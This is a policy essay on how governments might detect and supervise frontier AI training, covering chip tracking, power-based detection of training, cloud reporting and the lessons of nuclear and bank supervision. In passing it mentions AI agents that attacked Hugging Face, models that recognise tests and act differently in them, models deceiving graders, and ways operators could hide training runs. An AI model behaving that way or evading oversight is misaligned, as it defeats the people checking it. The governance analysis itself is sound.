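Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early plan for checking rules on large training runs, takes the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip to be 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of that speed. In one day (86,400 seconds) a chip then contributes

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

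A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold, takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives about 100 days as the length of a typical frontier run. To finish in that time, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s, or 39,000 if they ran at 30% of top speed. With chips three times as fast, it would need fewer than 10,000.

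If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 29,000 of them draw about 40 megawatts. The electricity supplier will notice a customer of that size but will not know what the chips are computing.

### A register of chips

In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips, so Shavit thought officials could count the chips as they left the factory and enter them in a register. The register would link each chip's serial number to an owner, who would have to report sales and losses, and inspectors would check a sample of the chips. Chips sold before the register began would be harder to trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that checks on known chips cannot rule out training in a secret data centre.

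The United States may soon require something similar for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, in March 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, as reported in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

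In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the final version. The Trump administration had not endorsed the measure as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

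Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Another worry is that controls built into chips could give outsiders a backdoor or let the manufacturer switch the chips off. Nvidia's own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, cannot disable a chip or change how it works. Nvidia designed it this way to address such fears, as Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

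Supporters reply that smuggling is already a serious problem. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites charges against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tag on every exported chip to show which country it goes to.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Requiring customers to accept tracking weakens Nvidia's own objection that it is infeasible. Still, Nvidia has not said how it will punish a customer that refuses, and the number of chips covered does not show how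 many smugglers the software would catch. The fear of a kill switch is a better objection to remote control than to location tracking, which can work without a kill switch.

The Act would help only a little with monitoring training. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and it would reveal little about training abroad, because a company can rent chips in another country without importing any (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026).

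### Identity checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers are better placed to know who is using a chip. Seferis and Fist note that providers already record customers' names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, as well as what hardware each customer requests and for how long. They assume that fewer than ten providers could host a frontier run, and propose that these providers check customers' identities and report large jobs to a central regulator. This would not work for a developer that owns its data centres, because the developer would be reporting on itself.

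A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has made some of these checks compulsory in practice, though its purpose is to stop companies from China and certain other countries from renting computing power abroad that they could not buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything.

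The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore covers many customers that are far from the frontier. It would not require a purely American developer to report a training run on 100,000 chips.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. The department had also supported a bill that would let it regulate this, which suggests it doubted that it already could.

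### Recognising a training run from outside

A customer that has rented 30,000 chips might be training a model, forecasting the weather or running a finished model for users, which engineers call inference. To identify training, Seferis and Fist propose sorting jobs by three measurements: the total computation, the computation per second and the speed of the connections between machines. If a job is above the limit on all three, the provider labels it as training. If only one or two are above the limit, the label is potential training and someone may inspect the job further.

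They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations for total computation, which is 1% of the American threshold, so that the provider can spot pieces of a larger run. The method counts the chips' theoretical speed, so a customer would reach this low limit by renting about 116 H100s for 100 days.

Power use can provide more specific evidence of training. In each step of training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, which takes less power. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, during which power use across the data centre jumped by tens of megawatts. Inference has no regular rhythm, because requests from users start and finish at different times.

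Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a simulated data centre's power supply could detect AI training. When the operator did not try to hide it, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, a data centre that was not training any models would set off about three false alarms daily. A real system would have to combine readings over a longer time, which the researchers also tried. Other computing work can trigger the detector if its power use rises and falls in a similar rhythm.

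In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. This is encouraging, but one chip is very different from a data centre, and an inspector would need physical access to attach the probe.

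Chips also measure their own power use and activity, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses these readings to identify training. No one has to install a probe, but the operator's software reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. Disguising the training can make any of these methods less likely to detect it, though this usually slows the training or requires extra computation.

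*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning is an obvious difficulty because the model spends much of its time producing rollouts, which is a form of inference.

### Shavit's scheme

Classifying a job shows that training is probably taking place. Shavit wanted to go further and let inspectors check whether a developer had described its training honestly, without handing them its secrets. The scheme has five steps:

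1. **Snapshots.** At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, since any change to the data changes the code. The developer stores the copy, and the chip or a server that the inspectors trust stores the hash.
2. **Training records.** The developer keeps the training data in the order it used them, the settings and a series of checkpoints. It gives the inspectors only hashes of these records.
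3. **Sampling.** Inspectors pick chips at random from the register, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. **Proof.** For each snapshot, the developer has to identify the training that produced it. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors rerun short stretches of that training and compare the results with the developer's next checkpoint.
5. **Checking the rules.** Programs on the same computers examine the records, for example to measure how much computation the run used or how the model scores on an agreed test.

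Inspectors do not have to visit every chip. Suppose that a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for an undeclared run lasting 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a given chip took at least one during the run is

1 − e^(−30/10) = 95%

A chip picked at random has a 9.5% chance of containing evidence of the run, and checking 24 chips gives a 91% chance of finding some. Smaller runs are much harder to find. If the run used only 100 chips, inspectors would have to check about 2,400 to have the same chance.

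The proof in step 4 is the weakest part. When Shavit wrote, researchers had already found ways to fake the existing proofs, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem. One suggestion was that developers commit to their training data before a run starts, but this is difficult with reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during the run. Shavit also had no simple way to distinguish chips training a model from chips doing climate research, and so accepted that some chips would have to be exempt.

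Later work has mostly tackled parts of the problem. Fleet Intelligence can report where chips are, and the power experiments can help identify training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the work it declared matched that traffic. This would avoid the need to trust the chips themselves. More ambitious designs, in which a chip could prove that it had not performed certain operations, are still at an early stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

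### What a government would learn

If these methods worked well, a government could learn that a large run was under way, where it was, roughly how much computation it used and often who was paying. It could then compare this with what developers had declared. A developer that had declared one run but was using its chips for two would have to explain the second.

None of this would show whether a run was dangerous. Shavit acknowledges that training a model to benefit society and training one for crime require the same hardware. Under the full scheme, inspectors could learn more by testing the model and searching its training data, but they would still need to know what to look for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have produced an ordinary pattern of power use. Chip tracking is useful for deciding where to send evaluators, who would then have to look for unknown risks in rollouts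 and checkpoints.

A developer can divide a training run among several accounts or providers so that none of them handles all of it, which may make even the run's size harder to establish. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could still detect this by adding up related jobs, but the providers would have to share information about their customers.

Distributed training poses a similar problem. Chips in one run normally exchange so much data that they have to be close together, which makes the run easier to find. Researchers have trained models at separate sites with about 500 times less communication, but those models had at most a billion weights, and it is unclear whether the method would work for frontier models. If it did, a government might have to look for many smaller data centres instead of one large one.

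Efficiency gains may matter most, and they also put the thresholds in statutes out of date. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a run that now needs 29,000 H100s would need about 1,100 in three years. A government could lower its threshold to keep up, but many more customers would then exceed it.

### Customers with no link to frontier AI

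Embedded evaluators mostly see the records of a company that builds frontier models and has agreed to let them in. Monitoring the cloud also exposes customers that don't build frontier models and haven't agreed to be monitored. For example, a drug company might rent 500 chips for 100 days to study proteins. The job would be well above the 10²⁴ limit, so a provider using Seferis and Fist's method would label it as at least potential training. The regulator would then know when the company had started a large project and how much it was spending, which is information its competitors would want.

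Because frontier runs are rare, even an accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent customers, just as an accurate monitor mostly flags harmless transcripts. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs and think unnecessary inspections are acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training. But most of the customers inspected unnecessarily would not be those companies. They may also have little legal protection, since under *United States v. Miller* a customer can lack a Fourth Amendment claim over business records that someone else holds.

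Detailed measurements can reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and other studies that reconstructed users' text. A probe installed to detect training might expose the questions a hospital sends to a chatbot. A meter that takes a few readings a second for the whole building should reveal much less.

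A government could also later use anti-smuggling software to watch what customers compute. According to Jacobs, Fleet Intelligence records location, how hard chips are working and how much data they exchange, and the last two are among the measurements that help identify training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. A law that relied on such software should state who receives the data and for what purpose.

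### Ways to reveal less

The simplest protection is a high threshold. Shavit leaves out personal computers and argues that policing what people do on them would be ethically unacceptable. A threshold near the frontier would also spare most businesses and universities. But efficiency gains will push governments to lower it, and at some point they will have to either miss some dangerous runs or monitor many ordinary customers. Raising the threshold for customers while requiring developers to declare smaller runs directly would ease this conflict, though it would not help with developers that lie.

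Providers can also report less about each customer. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with code numbers. This would help smaller customers, but a company that rents 29,000 chips would still be easy to identify because few others could afford that many. Providers could go further and report only totals until a job crossed the threshold, but the regulator would then find it much harder to notice a large run split into small jobs, because it could not connect the pieces.

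Cryptography could let a regulator check compliance while seeing few or none of the records. A provider could give the regulator a hash of each record as the work is done and keep the records. If a doubt arose later, the provider would open the relevant record on a computer that both sides trusted, and the regulator could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. The computer might report only whether the training run had broken a rule. In principle, a developer could instead use cryptographic methods to prove, without opening any records, that it had followed the rules, but in 2023 these methods were far too slow for frontier models.

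Someone still has to check that the hashes come from real chips. Shavit proposes that inspectors visit the data centre or have the sampled chips sent to a neutral site. An operator might prefer to send them, because it could remove sensitive storage first and keep inspectors out of the building. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, and five times as many chips would require about five times as many inspectors.

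## What nuclear inspectors and bank examiners show

A government that tracks chips can find a large training run, but it still needs people who can judge what is happening inside the run. American officials already do similar work year-round in two industries, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the banking agencies assign permanent teams to the largest banks. Both systems are decades old, so their records offer some evidence of whether people with standing access notice dangers that no rule describes.

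### A resident's day and an examiner's year

The NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They have an office on site and can enter almost any part of the plant at any time. The operator's staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Residents visit the control room, sit in on planning meetings, read staff reports of faults, and watch tests of safety equipment. Specialists from regional offices come for more technical work. Residents cannot shut a plant themselves, but the NRC can.

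Bank supervisors rely more on documents and conversation. Michael Bennett's essay on what he calls dedicated continuous supervision describes how the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises large banks. In 2014 it had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. The banks sent them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and reading these took most of the teams' time. Team members also met the banks' staff, from directors down to specialists, and asked questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They occasionally examined one subject in depth.

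Bennett thinks people overestimate the importance of basing inspectors inside a company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees US national banks, tends to station staff in them permanently, while British regulators tend not to. He puts more weight on broad rights to information and on a team that knows one firm well. AI supervisors would need to be on site mainly to examine a model's internal workings without having to take away a copy of its weights.

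Standing access can reveal things that a check against the rules would miss. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) gives an example from early international rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks had to hold capital against a promise to lend only if it lasted more than a year, so many offered promises that lasted just under a year. They obeyed the rule while taking more risk than its drafters had expected. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and wrote about it.

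This discovery was modest, but a monitoring body would hope to make others like it. An AI developer could similarly keep a training run just below 10²⁶ FLOP, and someone who knew the company's plans would be more likely to notice than someone who read its annual report.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still contained the water, which is under high pressure when the reactor runs. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling systems to protect the core.

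Resident inspectors worked at the plant while the hole was growing. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the inspectors had information about several signs of trouble, including boric acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the acid. But they did not know that these signs could point to serious corrosion, so they did not fully pass the information on to colleagues who might have known. The NRC had already warned operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988.

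The agency's headquarters had a separate chance to find the hole earlier. After dangerous cracks turned up in the same part of a reactor at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2001, the NRC asked similar plants to look for them. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of December, but the operator objected and the agency let the plant run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that this decision was strongly influenced by a wish to limit the operator's financial losses. The agency's chairman disputed that finding.

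The resident inspectors therefore saw the evidence but did not understand it. Headquarters understood the risk of cracks but did not know about the hole, and it let the reactor run for seven more weeks. In 2026, OpenAI's staff made much the same mistake as the resident inspectors when they noticed the agents' message board.

### The warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in size within a few years, mostly by serving technology companies and start-ups. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured, against about 45% for the industry. Uninsured depositors can lose money if their bank fails, so they have good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

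The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in rates would cut their value by roughly 6.2%. Rates rose by far more than one point in 2022. At the end of the year the bank reported $15bn of equity, but at market prices its equity was minus $3bn. The rules let it leave out losses on bonds it had not sold, so its capital looked comfortable.

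Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had recorded many other problems. The Fed's own review, published in April 2023, counted 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times the average at similar banks. Yet Tarullo finds that the supervisors looked almost exclusively at the bank's process for managing its cash, and hardly at how much cash it could raise. The published documents do not show that the supervisors understood how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank.

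The supervisors were also slow to act on the problems they did notice. In July 2022 the bank failed to meet a requirement to hold enough cash and easily sold assets for 30 days of stress. The supervisors took no action, apparently because they accepted management's argument that the shortfall was only "operational". When the bank's own models gave unwelcome results, the bank changed the models' assumptions. Tarullo says it is hard to imagine a clearer warning, but the supervisors did not respond quickly or toughly.

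On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8bn selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40bn the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100bn the day after. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

Bank analysts outside the government already knew about the losses on the bonds, so detecting them was not the main difficulty. The supervisors failed first to understand how the losses and the uninsured deposits would combine, and then to insist on changes. The 31 findings may have made this harder, because a team that is chasing improvements to a bank's procedures has less time to ask whether the bank is about to fail.

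### What two failures can prove

Corrosion and interest-rate risk are among the best-understood dangers in nuclear power and banking, yet supervisors with full access can misjudge them. A danger that nobody has described will be even harder to recognise, so placing a team inside an AI company does not ensure that it will find unknown risks.

But official reviews usually follow disasters, so they give a biased sample. When a supervisor persuades a bank to drop a dangerous plan, the public usually doesn't hear of it. Tarullo also warns that decisions look worse once everyone knows the outcome.

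Broader studies are more favourable to supervision. *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025) cites research in which banks with more oversight were safer than others, with steadier income and fewer loan losses, and just as profitable. Barr ran the Federal Reserve's supervision when Silicon Valley Bank failed, so he has a reputation to defend, though he also led the critical review of April 2023. Another study that Tarullo cites found that on-site examination makes supervision more effective.

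These studies mostly measure ordinary losses, not the discovery of new dangers. Tarullo accepts that supervision has made banks safer on the whole but doubts that it can deal with serious weaknesses in banks that comply with the rules. The 14th, 16th and 29th largest American banks failed within two months in 2023. The evidence supports standing supervision as a way to reduce known risks. For unknown risks, there are only scattered examples, such as the promises to lend for just under a year, and no reliable success rate.

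### Five conditions for continuous supervision

Standing teams of officials are expensive, and most industries manage without them. Bennett looks for features shared by nuclear power and finance that might justify the expense. He names three that make continuous supervision desirable (firms can game fixed rules, they are hard to understand, and their situation can change quickly) and two that make it worth paying for (accidents can do great damage, and there are few firms to watch).

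Bennett is unsure whether AI developers are especially likely to game rules, although they have a lot of money at stake. He does not discuss the fact that AI models can now recognise some tests and behave differently in them, so a fixed set of tests could mislead a supervisor even if the company were honest. Banks can arrange their loans to suit a rule, but the loans do not change in response to being examined. Frontier AI therefore meets this condition at least as well as banking does.

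It clearly meets the second condition too, since developers themselves often cannot explain what their models do. But complexity makes supervision harder as well as more necessary. According to Tarullo, the combined assets of the five largest American bank groups rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. Over the same years, the OCC's examiner staff grew by about 27%. Tarullo thinks it very unlikely that the average supervisor at a large bank has the skill to detect hidden risks. An AI agency would start with even less experience and would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies.

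The usual argument needs most care on speed. Bennett is right that a yearly inspection could miss a danger that appears and spreads between two visits. But Silicon Valley Bank had a standing team of supervisors, which did not help once the run began. Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) notes that the bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day. The supervisors' real chance to act was in the year before, when the bank's weakness was visibly growing. At OpenAI, the comparable period, from the first notes on the message board to the attack on Hugging Face, lasted two months.

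A supervisor who takes six months to agree on the wording of a warning may deliver it too late. An essay published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a London research group, lists the amount of labour required and fear of making mistakes among the obstacles to better bank supervision. If an AI agency copied the banking agencies' procedures as well as their powers, it would respond to problems only occasionally, even with continuous monitoring.

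Bennett simply assumes that the risks of AI accidents are at least of the same order as those in finance and nuclear power. Banks have a long record of failures that damaged whole economies. The case for monitoring AI training depends on incidents that did limited harm and on arguments about what more capable models could do. That may be enough to justify a small programme, but it is a weaker basis than bank supervisors have.

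AI most easily meets the condition of having few firms to supervise. The United States has 54 nuclear plants, while Bennett counts between three and six American companies at the AI frontier. A team of 20 at each of six companies would take 120 people and cost $48m a year, or $8m per company, at the $400,000 a person assumed earlier for embedded evaluators. These figures would change if cheaper training let dozens of companies train dangerously capable models, and Bennett would then consider lighter supervision for some of them.

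### No agreed measure of risk

Critics of the comparison can point out that nuclear and financial supervisors have ways to measure risk. Nuclear engineers estimate core damage frequency, the chance per year that a reactor's core will suffer severe damage. Banks calculate value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on their investments over a short period in all but the worst cases. AI has no equivalent that experts agree on. Bennett acknowledges this but thinks the lack of a measure favours supervision, because a legislature that cannot measure a risk cannot write a good rule about it either.

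He is right about rules, and banking is more like AI than it looks. Tarullo explains that nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure, so regulators use substitutes such as its capital. Silicon Valley Bank's capital made it look safer than it was. Congress has never specified how safe banks should be, so supervisors have had to use their own judgement.

Even an imperfect number helps a supervisor win an argument with a company. An examiner can tell a bank that its capital is below 8% and must rise. If a supervisor tells an AI developer that a model's behaviour seems odd, the developer may reply that its engineers have looked into it and are satisfied. Without a measure, the supervisor has to give way or insist without proof, and the company may reasonably call such insistence arbitrary.

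The lack of a measure could also lead AI supervisors to repeat the mistake made at Silicon Valley Bank. Bennett says that supervisors generally begin with a firm's process for managing risk and examine the risk itself only occasionally. AI supervisors might do the same because anyone can check whether a developer has a safety committee, but few people can tell whether a model is deceptive. Since a developer with excellent procedures could still have a dangerous model, supervisors would need to read rollouts and test checkpoints themselves routinely, not only after finding a fault in the paperwork.

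### The case for an AI supervisor

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train a model above a compute threshold unless they submitted to supervision. Officials would receive regular reports and could then ask for more, interview staff and observe internal meetings. At first they might do little except learn, and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a model's release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

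Wills argues that this approach suits AI because many of the worst dangers are still speculative. The state would learn about AI and set up early warnings without committing to strict rules that might soon be outdated. Companies would also have a reason to be open, because openness could earn them lighter treatment. He admits that officials might become too deferential, use their powers arbitrarily, take on more and more subjects, or attract spies seeking the companies' secrets.

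His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

The first part of that test has become harder to judge since he wrote, because private evaluators now work inside two of the companies. They provide some of the same insight without giving officials more power, but they cannot order the companies to do anything. The third part is the most doubtful, because access and legal powers are not enough if the people who have them misread the evidence or hesitate, as happened at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank.

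However, a supervisor's powers do matter. When Congress created the system of national banks in 1863, the OCC's main sanction was to close a bank, which was so drastic that the agency often tolerated violations. Congress later added milder remedies, including orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fines in 1978. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including the nuclear one, and finds that such systems work less well if any of four elements is weak: the overseer's capacity, the requirements, the checks or the enforcement. An AI supervisor that could only write reports or revoke a licence would face much the same problem as the early OCC.

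Two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School made a similar case for bank-style supervision in 2026. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post hostile to the proposal, quotes their argument that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone and too dynamic for a single approval. The professors want industry fees to pay for an AI supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders, and the president could remove them. Its expert staff would have some protection from daily political pressure.

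The blog post replies that examiners inside the banks missed an elementary mistake: the banks borrowed short-term and lent long-term without keeping the two in balance. It also doubts that the government can protect AI secrets from Chinese spies or from its own staff. The first objection is fair, but it applies equally to private evaluators, who have even less experience. The second is a good reason to keep model weights on the companies' own computers, but it doesn't justify withholding all evidence from officials.

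### Capture by money and by culture

Regulatory capture is the tendency of overseers to serve the interests of those they oversee. Capture by money often happens through jobs: if a company pays several times a government salary, a supervisor who hopes to work there may avoid antagonizing the company. Capture by culture is harder to notice. People who spend years among clever, prestigious colleagues at one company may come to see its problems as its staff do, without hoping for any reward. Supervision is especially exposed to both kinds of capture because supervisors choose what to examine and few outsiders see those choices.

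A 2019 Government Accountability Office report on how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises large banks concluded that the agency could better address the risk of regulatory capture. The report is good evidence that a well-established supervisor can have gaps in its safeguards against capture. It is weaker evidence that capture occurred, because it assessed the agency's precautions and did not measure how many examiners had become too lenient with their banks.

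Tarullo is not convinced that the hope of a bank job generally explains lenient supervision, since banks may prefer to hire examiners who have proved rigorous. He worries more about pressure from outside the bank. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on these loans. Most voters want credit now and think about bank failures later, and AI users may likewise want a better model now and think about its risks later.

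Attempts to keep supervisors honest can also make them worse at their work. If their superiors require them to follow a standard procedure and justify every departure from it, they have less room to be lenient, but they also have less reason to pursue a hunch. This is a serious drawback when they are searching for unknown risks.

Bennett reproduces a list of remedies that Wills collected from existing supervisors. The main ones would each work differently for AI:

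- **Rotation.** Supervisors move to another institution at least every five years. Hughes, in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, a newspaper column by one of Facebook's founders, suggests three years for AI because the field changes so fast. But with only three to six companies, a supervisor who rotates goes straight from one developer's secrets to its rival's.
- **Cooling-off periods.** Supervisors wait several years before they may work for a company they supervised. This weakens the lure of a job, but an engineer whose skills may be out of date in three years will hesitate to join the agency in the first place.
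- **Reviews across firms.** Supervisors examine the same subject at several companies at once. No single company can then define what is normal.
- **Overlapping agencies and outside review.** A second body examines the same firm or checks the supervisors' work, so a company would have to win over both. For AI this means that more people have access to the secrets.

Reviews across firms look the most useful. A discovery at another plant led the NRC to ask about cracks at Davis-Besse, while the inspectors on site had grown used to the deposits. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured deposits were most alarming when compared with those of other banks. Such reviews can also reveal dangers spread across an industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) argues that reviewing models one at a time cannot manage risks that build up across developers. For instance, if all the frontier companies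 used similar graders in training, they might all be teaching their models the same bad habit.

In April 2026, however, the Federal Reserve's leadership restricted reviews across banks and required specific approval for each one. Tarullo accepts some limits, because supervisors had used these reviews to impose particular procedures on banks, but thinks this restriction may go too far.

Better pay would make supervisors less tempted by jobs in industry. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a self-regulatory organisation that the industry would fund and that could ignore government pay limits. It concedes that the industry might capture such a body but argues that technology companies already have great influence through private lobbying. They do, but a supervisor whose employer depends on the industry for money has a new reason to be lenient.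 Funding a public agency through compulsory fees would be safer, though it would not guarantee the agency's independence. The American banking agencies fund themselves, yet in 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Bank supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential, including the ratings they give to banks. Confidentiality makes managers more willing to admit problems, and it keeps a supervisor's warning from causing the failure it was meant to prevent. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors rushed to withdraw their money when the bank announced that it needed capital, and they might have done so just as fast if the Federal Reserve had published a warning.

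AI developers have no depositors, so that part of the argument mostly does not apply to them. A report that a model deceives its graders might lower a company's value but would not suddenly make the model more dangerous. Secrecy still makes sense for weights, training methods, weaknesses that an attacker could use, and some tests. Hughes wants AI companies to face emergency scenarios they have not seen beforehand, as in the annual stress tests of large American banks. The banks have since gained more warning, because the Federal Reserve said in late 2024 that it would open its scenarios to public comment.

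Because supervision is secret, outsiders hear about a supervisor's mistakes only when the supervisor is too strict. A bank knows when this happens and can complain to the agency's leaders or a friendly member of Congress. If a supervisor is too lenient, the bank has no reason to complain and the public has no way to know, so years may pass before a shock exposes the error. A government can also quietly relax supervision by telling staff to look less closely, without changing any published rule.

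Since 1991, American law has required the responsible agency's inspector general to investigate and report publicly when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve went further and released many of its original supervisory documents. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had supervised the other two banks, did not release its own, so the public knows much less about how its staff reached their decisions.

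Nuclear supervision is more open than bank supervision. The NRC routinely publishes inspection reports on each plant, apart from sensitive security matters, so local residents and independent engineers can check whether the agency followed up a problem. Publication did not prevent the failure at Davis-Besse, because inspectors cannot report a danger they have not recognised. But a public report can reach someone who understands a detail better than its author did. An AI supervisor could publish a description of each unexplained behaviour, without the training methods behind it, once the developer had fixed any weakness that an attacker could exploit.

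## When monitoring becomes unaccountable surveillance

Monitoring becomes unaccountable surveillance when neither those subject to it nor the public can learn its scope, contest it or end it. Monitors may need to keep their findings secret, but secrecy about their powers is more dangerous. Although bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, anyone can read the statutes that give them their powers, and a bank can challenge their orders in court.

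That definition needs more detail to be applied to a real programme. Much of the detail comes from a spying case in which judges decided how a state may watch people it does not suspect.

### What judges required of British intelligence

The case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). British intelligence services had collected international communications in bulk and searched them. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges for the most important cases, held that a state may do this. But it asks whether the state's law clearly defines eight things:

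1. the grounds for authorising interception
2. the circumstances in which the services may intercept a person's communications
3. the procedure for authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for sharing it
6. the limits on how long interception and storage last, and the rules on deletion
7. supervision by an independent authority with power to deal with violations
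8. independent review afterwards, with similar powers

The judges expect suspicion for wiretaps in criminal investigations, but they did not require it for bulk interception. They considered it less relevant there because bulk interception is mainly preventive and may have no specific target. The same is true of searching a training run for unknown risks. The judges also accepted fairly wide grounds for interception, provided other safeguards made up for them. This helps an AI monitoring body, which cannot describe an unknown danger narrowly, but it also means a body with a vague purpose needs stricter rules on everything else.

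Authorisation must come from a body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court. The services need not list every search term in advance, but they must describe the categories. If a term identifies an individual, as an email address does, a second person must check the justification before anyone uses the term.

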